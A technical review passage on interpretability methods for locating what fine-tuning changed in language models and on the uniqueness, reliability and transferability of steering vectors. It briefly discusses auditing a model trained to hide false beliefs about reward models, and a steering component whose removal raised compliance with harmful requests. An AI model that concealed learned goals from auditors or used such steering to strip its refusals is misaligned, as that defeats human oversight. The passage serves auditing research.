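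The hardest test used a model with 70 billion weights that had learned 52 false beliefs and had then learned to hide them. The beliefs were about the preferences of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The top tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. For instance, "chocolate" matches the belief that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. Some matches are less convincing, because words like "math" and "Tech" would fit many possible beliefs. It would help to know how many beliefs an unrelated list of tokens would match by chance. An auditor who saw "chocolate" would still have to work out what the model believes about it.

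The choice of text also affected the results. Spanish and multilingual text brought up colour words, which fit a belief about answers in Spanish. This is the conditional case again, where a change that acts only on Spanish input won't show up in English text.

### Do learned dictionaries beat plain subtraction?

A single average merges everything that fine-tuning changed. A crosscoder tries to separate the changes by learning one dictionary of directions for both models. Like a sparse autoencoder, it describes each activation using a few active entries, but every entry has two output vectors, one for each model. The models share an entry if its two vectors are about equally long, but if one vector is far longer, the entry appears to belong only to that vector's model.

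Early crosscoders could make a shared concept look exclusive to one model because they encouraged sparsity with a penalty on the size of the active entries. This penalty can shrink a concept's vector to nothing in the model where the concept is weaker, or split one shared concept into two entries, one per model. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude that the training objective accounts for some of the entries that seemed exclusive to one model, though nobody has estimated how many.

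Crosscoders also tend to miss narrow changes. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, point out that a crosscoder earns most of its training reward by reconstructing what the two models share. With only a few active entries allowed at a time, a rare change seldom gets one. They therefore put the subtraction into the training objective. Besides reconstructing both activations, their crosscoder must minimise

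|Δ − (D_ft − D_orig)z|²,

where Δ is the difference between the two activations, the D's contain the output vectors for each model, and z says how active each entry is. A fifth of the dictionary is reserved for shared features, and these entries can't contribute to this term.

Kassem and colleagues tested ten narrowly fine-tuned models of the same four kinds that Minder and colleagues studied. They counted a method as successful on a model if an entry had a sensible meaning and steering with it changed the model's behaviour as expected. Their method succeeded on all ten models, an earlier crosscoder with designated shared entries on six, and simpler versions on four or five. To check for false alarms, they compared a model with an identical copy of itself, and no entry stood out. This is an easy test because Δ is exactly zero. Comparing two models fine-tuned on different neutral texts would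 be a harder test.

The crosscoder did not outperform the Activation Difference Lens, which is the important comparison here. The two got similar grades for false facts and bad advice, both got full marks for the word game, and the lens did better on the cat-loving model. The conditions were also unequal, because the crosscoder's grader saw the texts that activated an entry most, and the training texts included the fine-tuning data by default. If some of the texts it saw came from that data, the grader could have identified the topic directly from them. However, Kassem and colleagues report that leaving the fine-tuning data out made no qualitative difference.

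The texts that most strongly activate a direction are weak evidence of what it represents. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people looked for patterns in the sentences that most activated single coordinates of the language model BERT. They found patterns in 80% of cases, compared with 82% for random directions. The steering tests are therefore better evidence for the crosscoder's entries.

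The lens identified the general topic for 82% of models without an agent questioning them. Kassem and colleagues present their method as less work because it doesn't require such an agent either, but the lens averages over 50,000 token positions, while the crosscoder trains on about 200 million tokens.

Results for steering within a single model are similar. In AxBench, the difference of means scored 0.239 out of 2 on average, and sparse autoencoder entries scored 0.165. Shi and colleagues add that the difference of means won 58.7% of the comparisons on individual concepts. They also cite a 2026 study by Jørgensen and Hansen, in which entries chosen using labelled examples instead of automatic descriptions steered almost as well as a LoRA adapter. Some of the poor results for dictionaries may therefore come from picking the wrong entry.

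A dictionary is more likely to be worth the effort when fine-tuning has changed several things. In models trained on bad advice, the Delta-Crosscoder found one entry that made answers more harmful and another that made the model refuse requests, including harmless ones. Each could be strengthened or weakened separately, whereas an average difference would have combined them in fixed proportions.

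## Whether a direction is unique, reliable and reusable

A steering experiment succeeds when adding a direction to a model's activations produces the expected behaviour. One such success doesn't establish any of three separate claims: that the model represents the concept by that direction, that the direction will work on other inputs, or that other models can use it too.

### The non-identifiability argument

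Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering experiments can't single out one direction. Their argument has four steps:

1. Adding a small push αv to an activation changes the scores of the next tokens by about αJv. The matrix J, called the Jacobian, lists how strongly each score responds to each coordinate of the activation.
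2. If J has a lower rank than the activation has coordinates, some vectors v₀ satisfy Jv₀ = 0. These vectors form the null space of J.
3. Then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect on the output.
4. Any multiple of v₀ would do as well, so infinitely many vectors steer the model equally well, and its outputs can't show which of them is "the" direction for the concept.

For example, if the scores depend only on the first two of three coordinates, then (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is only 0.20.

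The third step is plain algebra, so the argument depends on whether a suitable null space exists. J has a row for every token in the vocabulary, many more rows than columns, so its shape doesn't guarantee one. J does have at least one null direction in these models, because they rescale the final activation to a standard length before scoring the tokens, so making that activation slightly longer doesn't change the scores. But this null direction varies from prompt to prompt, because it depends on the activation.

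This is a serious problem because Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent only if they give the same outputs on *every* prompt, so v₀ has to lie in the null space of every prompt. If one prompt's scores are unaffected only by the third coordinate, and another's only by the second, each prompt has a null direction but they have none in common. More generally, if the scores for each prompt depend on r directions, the scores for N prompts can depend on as many as Nr. The paper gives r = 57 for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, so 72 prompts with unrelated directions would be enough to leave no common null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the scores for all prompts depend on largely the same directions, but they don't measure it.

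The figure of 57 doesn't come from J either. Venkatesh and Kurapath recorded activations for 200 prompts and counted the directions in which these varied noticeably. They found about 60 in Llama and between 116 and 139 in Qwen2.5-3B, which has 2,048 dimensions. If they recorded one activation per prompt, the activations couldn't vary in more than 199 directions, so most dimensions would have looked unused however many the model uses. The paper miscalculates the unused share as 86% to 94%, when its own counts give 93% to 99%. The output may well respond to a direction in which activations rarely vary, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't shown the two kinds of null space to be the same.

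### What the experiments show

They tested the argument in both models with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a difference of means v from 50 contrast pairs, then steered the model with v and with v + u, where u was a random vector of length 1 at right angles to v. Classifiers scored how strongly the answers to 100 prompts showed the trait. They compared the two sets of scores using Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible.

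Over ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Two independent sets of 100 scores from the same distribution would differ by about 0.11 on average, so the perturbations made hardly any detectable difference. With 50 random vectors, d was larger for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama, averaging between 0.24 and 0.29. When Venkatesh and Kurapath compared several kinds of prompt, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the most familiar kind. They attribute this to the variance of the classifiers, but a larger variance would make d smaller.

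A random perturbation should do little even without a null space. The paper doesn't give the length of v, but if it is 5, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 produces a vector whose cosine with v is 0.98, so the direction barely changes. A random direction also overlaps very little with the directions that affect politeness, so adding it can change the text without making the text more or less polite.

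One experiment avoids the problem of length by making the perturbation as long as v. Its results suggest that the perturbation does not lie in the null space, where it would hardly move the token scores. In Qwen, adding the perturbation to v moved the scores 85% to 105% as far as v itself had moved them from the unsteered model. In Llama, it moved them 54% to 84% as far.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise another comparison from the same data, in which perturbing v changed the scores 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v with a random vector of equal length. But v + u is |v| away from v, while the random vector is about √2|v| away. If score changes were simply proportional to distance, the ratio would be 1/√2 = 0.71, and the five ratios for Qwen are all between 0.67 and 0.73.

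They also compared v with the first principal component of the activations. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet d never exceeded about 0.25. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and d was only 0.19. This may be because neither vector affected sentiment much, which is a simpler explanation than two largely opposite vectors having the same effect. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the method could equally have returned the reverse vector, whose first-order effect is the opposite. To rule out weak steering, we would need to know how far v moved each trait from its unsteered level. The paper plots unsteered scores as the starting point of a chart but gives no effect size for steering itself.

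So the experiments don't establish that v belongs to a large family of equivalent vectors. They also don't cast doubt on the subtraction of means, because the data fully determine the difference, including any part that doesn't affect the output. The argument does show that successful steering can't prove that a direction is unique. Shafran and Geva's restricted probes, which often steered about as well as the difference of means, are better evidence that several directions can work.

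### The cylindrical representation hypothesis

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a component at right angles to the ideal steering direction can also determine whether steering works. For a single prompt, the axis of the cylinder is the vector from the prompt's activation to one that would produce a fluent answer expressing the target concept. This vector is a sum of contributions from several concepts, which need not be orthogonal to one another. Because the sum lies along the axis, the parts of the contributions at right angles to it must cancel out.

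A steering vector averaged over many prompts won't point exactly along the axis of any one prompt. The component perpendicular to that axis helps the target concept when it points in some directions, which the paper calls sensitive sectors, and helps competing concepts when it points in others. Two steering vectors at the same angle to the axis can therefore have different effects.

The difference doesn't reveal which sectors are sensitive, because different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same vector. For example, (1, 1) could be the sum of concepts along (1, 0) and (0, 1), or a third concept by itself. This ambiguity is unavoidable if a model has more concepts than dimensions.

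Gao and colleagues studied steering vectors for 100 concepts in Gemma-2B and LLaMA2-7B. They split each vector into a part along the prompt's own axis and a part at right angles to it, then shrank the second part by varying amounts. When they kept more of the second part, both the concept and incoherent text appeared at lower steering strengths. This part evidently affects the output, but a vector that keeps more of it is also longer, so some of the effect may come from the extra length.

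The evidence for the cylinder itself is weaker. To map the region around a prompt, the researchers optimised 20 steering vectors with different limits on their length and took their main direction as the axis. All 20 started as multiples of the same difference vector, so a dominant axis was almost guaranteed. Sensitive sectors are not very surprising either, because wherever the loss changes perpendicular to the axis, it will be lower on one side than on the other. Prompts with similar axes were no more likely than others to need the same steering strength (the correlation was −0.03). That fits the hypothesis, but noisy measurements would give the same result.

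### Inputs that move the wrong way

*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan et al., 2024) provided the first systematic evidence that steering is unreliable. The study used contrastive activation addition to build vectors for many behaviours in two chat models. A vector's effect often varied widely between inputs, and for a substantial share of inputs it was the opposite of the one intended. Some effects also depended on the answer letter. Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model also tended to be hard to steer in the other, so the problem seems to lie more in the behaviour or its dataset than in the model.

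To first order, steering by adding αv to an activation changes the score for a behaviour by αg·v, where g is the gradient of the score at that activation. Since g varies with the input, so does the effect. If g·v is normally distributed across inputs with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, 16% of inputs move the wrong way. With a standard deviation of 2, 31% do, although the average effect is the same.

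In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for properties of the training activations that predict such failures. The thesis covers 36 sets of 1,000 questions, each question with two possible answers. One set tests whether Llama 2-7B-Chat chooses $10 now or $100 in a week. For each set, Braun built a vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others, measuring how much steering raised the score of the answer that shows the target behaviour, relative to the other answer. A question counted as "anti-steerable" if steering lowered this relative score.

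Braun found that steering was more reliable for behaviours where the differences from individual pairs agreed better with the average difference. For example, if two pairs differ by (2, 1) and (2, −1), the average difference is (2, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.89 with it. If they differ by (1, 2) and (1, −2), the average is (1, 0), which points in the same direction, but the cosines are only 0.45.

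The other predictor is how well the two sets of activations separate along the line through their means. The discriminability index measures this:

d′ = (m₊ − m₋) / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²)).

Here m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the two sets along the line, and the σ's are their standard deviations. Suppose the activations with the behaviour average 6 and those without it average 2. If both standard deviations are 2, d′ is 4/2 = 2, and a cut-off halfway between the means classifies 84% of normally distributed activations correctly. If both standard deviations are 4, d′ is 1 and the same cut-off classifies 69% correctly. Datasets with better separation were easier to steer.

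The two predictors can disagree. If three questions have positions 0, 10 and 20 without the behaviour and 4, 14 and 24 with it, every pair differs by 4, so the agreement is perfect. But each set has a standard deviation of 8.2, so d′ is only 0.49, because the questions' positions differ from each other much more than the behaviour shifts them.

Part of the correlation between d′ and steering may arise because well-separated datasets get a larger push relative to their normal variation. At a strength of 1, steering moves every activation by the distance between the two means, which is d′ standard deviations. With a d′ of 2, this moves a typical activation without the behaviour to the middle of those with it, while with a d′ of 0.5, most activations stay within their original range. Giving every dataset a push of the same relative size would show how much of the correlation remains.

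Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. That is plausible, but poor agreement could also come from contrast pairs that mix several concepts. The results also come from one model with 7 billion weights and from two-answer questions. Gao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bas and Novak to support the view that separation doesn't always predict steering success.

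The thesis also contains better evidence about uniqueness than the perturbation tests. Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but performed similarly overall, and behaviours that were easy to steer with one type of prompt tended to be easy with the others. Repeating a method with differently worded prompts may therefore produce a new direction that works about as well as the old one.

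### Splitting a mixed direction

If the pairs disagree because they contain several concepts, one can try to separate the concepts. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, do this for differences between medical and general text, and between unsafe and safe answers. Their method works as follows:

1. Match the activation at each token of the positive texts with the most similar activation in a batch from the negative texts, and subtract.
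2. Train a small sparse autoencoder on these differences. It has 16 directions and uses about four of them to rebuild each difference.
3. Steer the model with each direction, and have a language model describe what changed.
4. Keep the directions whose descriptions are relevant, distinct and borne out on new prompts.

The matching in step 1 should cancel much of what depends on the token itself. But several positive activations may be matched to the same negative activation, so the average of the differences between matched activations isn't exactly the ordinary difference of means.

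To measure how pure a direction is, they steered the model's answers to 128 instructions and had a language model name the most prominent new concept in each answer. They then turned these names into text embeddings and averaged the cosines between all pairs. A direction that always adds the same concept gets a high score. They also tried singular value decomposition (SVD) in place of the autoencoder. The scores for the two methods are averages over the directions that survived step 4:

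| Data and model | Layer | Difference of means | Autoencoder | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.185 | 0.331 | 0.396 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 0.205 | 0.329 | 0.452 |
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 0.176 | 0.455 | 0.554 |
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 0.143 | 0.406 | 0.325 |
| Unsafe, Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.504 | 0.438 | 0.384 |
| Unsafe, Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 0.241 | 0.423 | 0.446 |
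| Unsafe, Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 0.193 | 0.551 | 0.373 |
| Unsafe, Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 0.155 | 0.291 | 0.385 |

The autoencoder's directions were purer than the difference of means in seven of the eight settings, and SVD did about as well as the autoencoder. The filter in step 4 accounts for some of the improvement. When Hiramatsu and colleagues applied it to randomly chosen token differences, those that passed were also more consistent, though in most settings fewer of them passed and they scored lower than the autoencoder's directions.

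Purity doesn't mean that a direction represents the intended concept. The difference of means with the highest score, 0.504, was meant to represent unsafe content in general, but it was too narrow and mostly made Qwen write about cyberattacks, which is why it was consistent.

Splitting the unsafe direction also showed that some of its components made the model call a request illegal or withhold the details. In Qwen at layer 13, adding the whole direction raised a score for complying with harmful requests only from 0.018 to 0.057. Projecting out one of these components raised the score to 0.352, so that component had apparently been counteracting the rest of the direction. In the other three settings, removing a component of this kind changed the score by 0.07 or less.

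The decomposition by Hiramatsu and colleagues depends on the random seed, the data and the number of directions, although the concepts were broadly similar across seeds. The researchers do not claim it is unique. They used language models to interpret, select and score the directions, without human labels to check them against.

### New prompts

A direction often has a weaker effect on new prompts, even in the same model. When Tan and colleagues added instructions for or against a behaviour to the prompt, their steering vectors had smaller effects. The vectors generalised best when the model tended to show the behaviour without steering.

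Venkatesh and Kurapath also changed the topic and genre of their prompts, but they compared v only with a perturbed copy of itself. The two would have looked alike even if both had stopped working on the new prompts.

One could also recompute the direction on the new prompts and check its cosine similarity with the old one. A high cosine is reassuring, though a confound present in both sets of prompts would raise it too. A low cosine isn't conclusive either, because Braun's seven types of prompt produced different directions with similar effects. Finding out whether the old direction works on the new prompts requires steering with it and counting the inputs that move the wrong way.

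### Later checkpoints

People often continue to train a model after someone has edited it. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether the edit lasts. They found a direction d for brevity and built it into the weights by changing the matrices that write to the residual stream from W to W + a·ddᵀW. This amplifies whatever the matrices write along d. They then continued training each edited model in two ways, with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and with reinforcement learning on a reward model's scores. The table gives the average length, in tokens, of answers to requests for a very brief summary:

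| Model | Original | Edited | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |

The brevity survived in most cases, but supervised fine-tuning removed all of it in SOLAR and most of it in Qwen. After reinforcement learning, the edited models averaged 59.4 tokens and unedited models given the same training averaged 95.9, so the training alone doesn't explain the short answers in the last column. The two kinds of training used different data, so the table can't show which removes more of an edit's effect in general. Supervised fine-tuning also removed most of the edit's effect on a second behaviour, where about 0.1% of the training examples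 opposed the edit.

However, fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit to the weights in any run, including the runs in which the behaviour returned. The behaviour can return while the edit remains because other weights can compensate. For example, if two weights contribute 5 and 0 to an output and an edit lowers the first contribution to 2, further training can restore the output to 5 by raising the second contribution to 3. Testing the model's behaviour is therefore necessary even when the edit is still in the weights.

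Glass and colleagues didn't test whether the old direction could still steer a model after its behaviour had returned. They suspect it could not, but point out that anyone who steers activations while the model runs can recompute the direction after each round of training.

An old task vector can be added entry by entry to a later checkpoint of the same model. The two checkpoints have the same architecture, and the later one was trained from the earlier one, so their weights correspond. The effect may still differ, because further training changes how the output responds to each weight.

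### Other base models

Models that started from different random weights don't share coordinates, even if they have the same architecture. For example, an attention head compares a query vector with a key vector by taking their dot product. If the query is (1, 2) and the key is (3, 1), the result is 5. Swapping the two coordinates in both vectors gives (2, 1) and (1, 3), and the result is still 5. The model behaves identically, so training doesn't favour either order. If a weight change lengthens the query along its first coordinate in one model, the equivalent change in a model with the swapped order acts on the second coordinate, and the cosine between the two changes is zero.

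Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, measured how far this goes in practice. They took seven CLIP models with the same architecture but different pre-training (the "backbones" of the title), and trained a LoRA adapter for each of eight image tasks on each of them. They repeated every run three times, which gave 168 adapters. These were the average cosines between adapters from different runs:

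| Base model | Task | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0.424 |
| Same | Different | 0.014 |
| Different | Same | 0.0002 |

Adapters trained for the same task on two different base models are practically orthogonal. Kawamoto and colleagues prove that this should happen under two assumptions. First, reordering a model's head coordinates or flipping their signs before training reorders or flips the update in the same way. Second, separately trained models have random and independent coordinate orders and signs. The expected cosine between the adapters is then zero, and its typical size is at most about 0.007 for an update spread evenly over all the heads.

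In the additive model, the first row's cosine of 0.424 means that only 42% of an adapter's squared length recurs across training runs, and the rest is specific to each run. Averaging the adapters from three runs would raise the recurring share to about 69%.

They also applied the adapters to models other than their own. Averaged over all tasks and models, the accuracies were:

| Adapters added | Accuracy |
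|---|---|
| None | 59.9% |
| The model's own | 90.3% |
| The other six models' adapters for the same task | 59.9% |
| All seven | 90.1% |
| One adapter trained on all seven models together | 89.3% |

Six adapters that work very well in their own models did not help a seventh. They also did almost no harm, although the sum of six orthogonal adapters is about 2.4 times as long as one of them. This is much stronger evidence than the steering experiments provide that a large change in an unrelated direction can have little effect on a model. The last two rows show that a single update can work for all seven models, whether it is the sum of their separate adapters or one adapter trained on all of them. In the sum, almost all of each model's benefit comes from its own adapter.

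Kawamoto and colleagues correctly identified the base model of all 168 adapters by measuring the cosine between each adapter's direction and those of known adapters, even when the known adapters were for other tasks. Weight differences from several base models are therefore likely to group by base model instead of by concept.

Using a difference in another model requires translating it first. Kawamoto and colleagues cite several methods for this, including one that projects an update onto a subspace and one that fits a rotation from a few examples. The idea behind a rotation is easiest to see with activations. Run both models on the same texts, call the activations xᵢ in the first and yᵢ in the second, and find the rotation Q that minimises

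Σ|Qxᵢ − yᵢ|².

If a rotation Q maps the first model's activations to the second's, a direction r in the first model becomes Qr in the second. A weight change ΔW becomes Q_out ΔW Q_inᵀ, where Q_out and Q_in are the rotations for the layer's outputs and inputs. This assumes that the two models differ mainly by a rotation, which is roughly true at best and impossible if they have different widths. A general linear map can handle different widths, but it has more free parameters and needs more text to fit them.

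The map also depends on the texts used to fit it. A set of n texts can't determine the map in more than n directions, so a few texts about cooking may not show where it should send the honesty direction. If the texts include the contrast pairs for honesty, and Qxᵢ is close to yᵢ for each of them, then Qr will be close to the second model's own difference of means. The translation would then add nothing, because subtracting the means in the second model gives nearly the same direction. A fair test would be to fit the map on texts unrelated to the concept and then compare the translated direction with the one computed directly in the second model.

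For activations, it is usually simpler to recompute the direction in the new model from the same contrast pairs, which takes only one pass over the texts. Translation is more useful for weight differences, because the alternative is to repeat the fine-tuning, and the training data may be private or lost.
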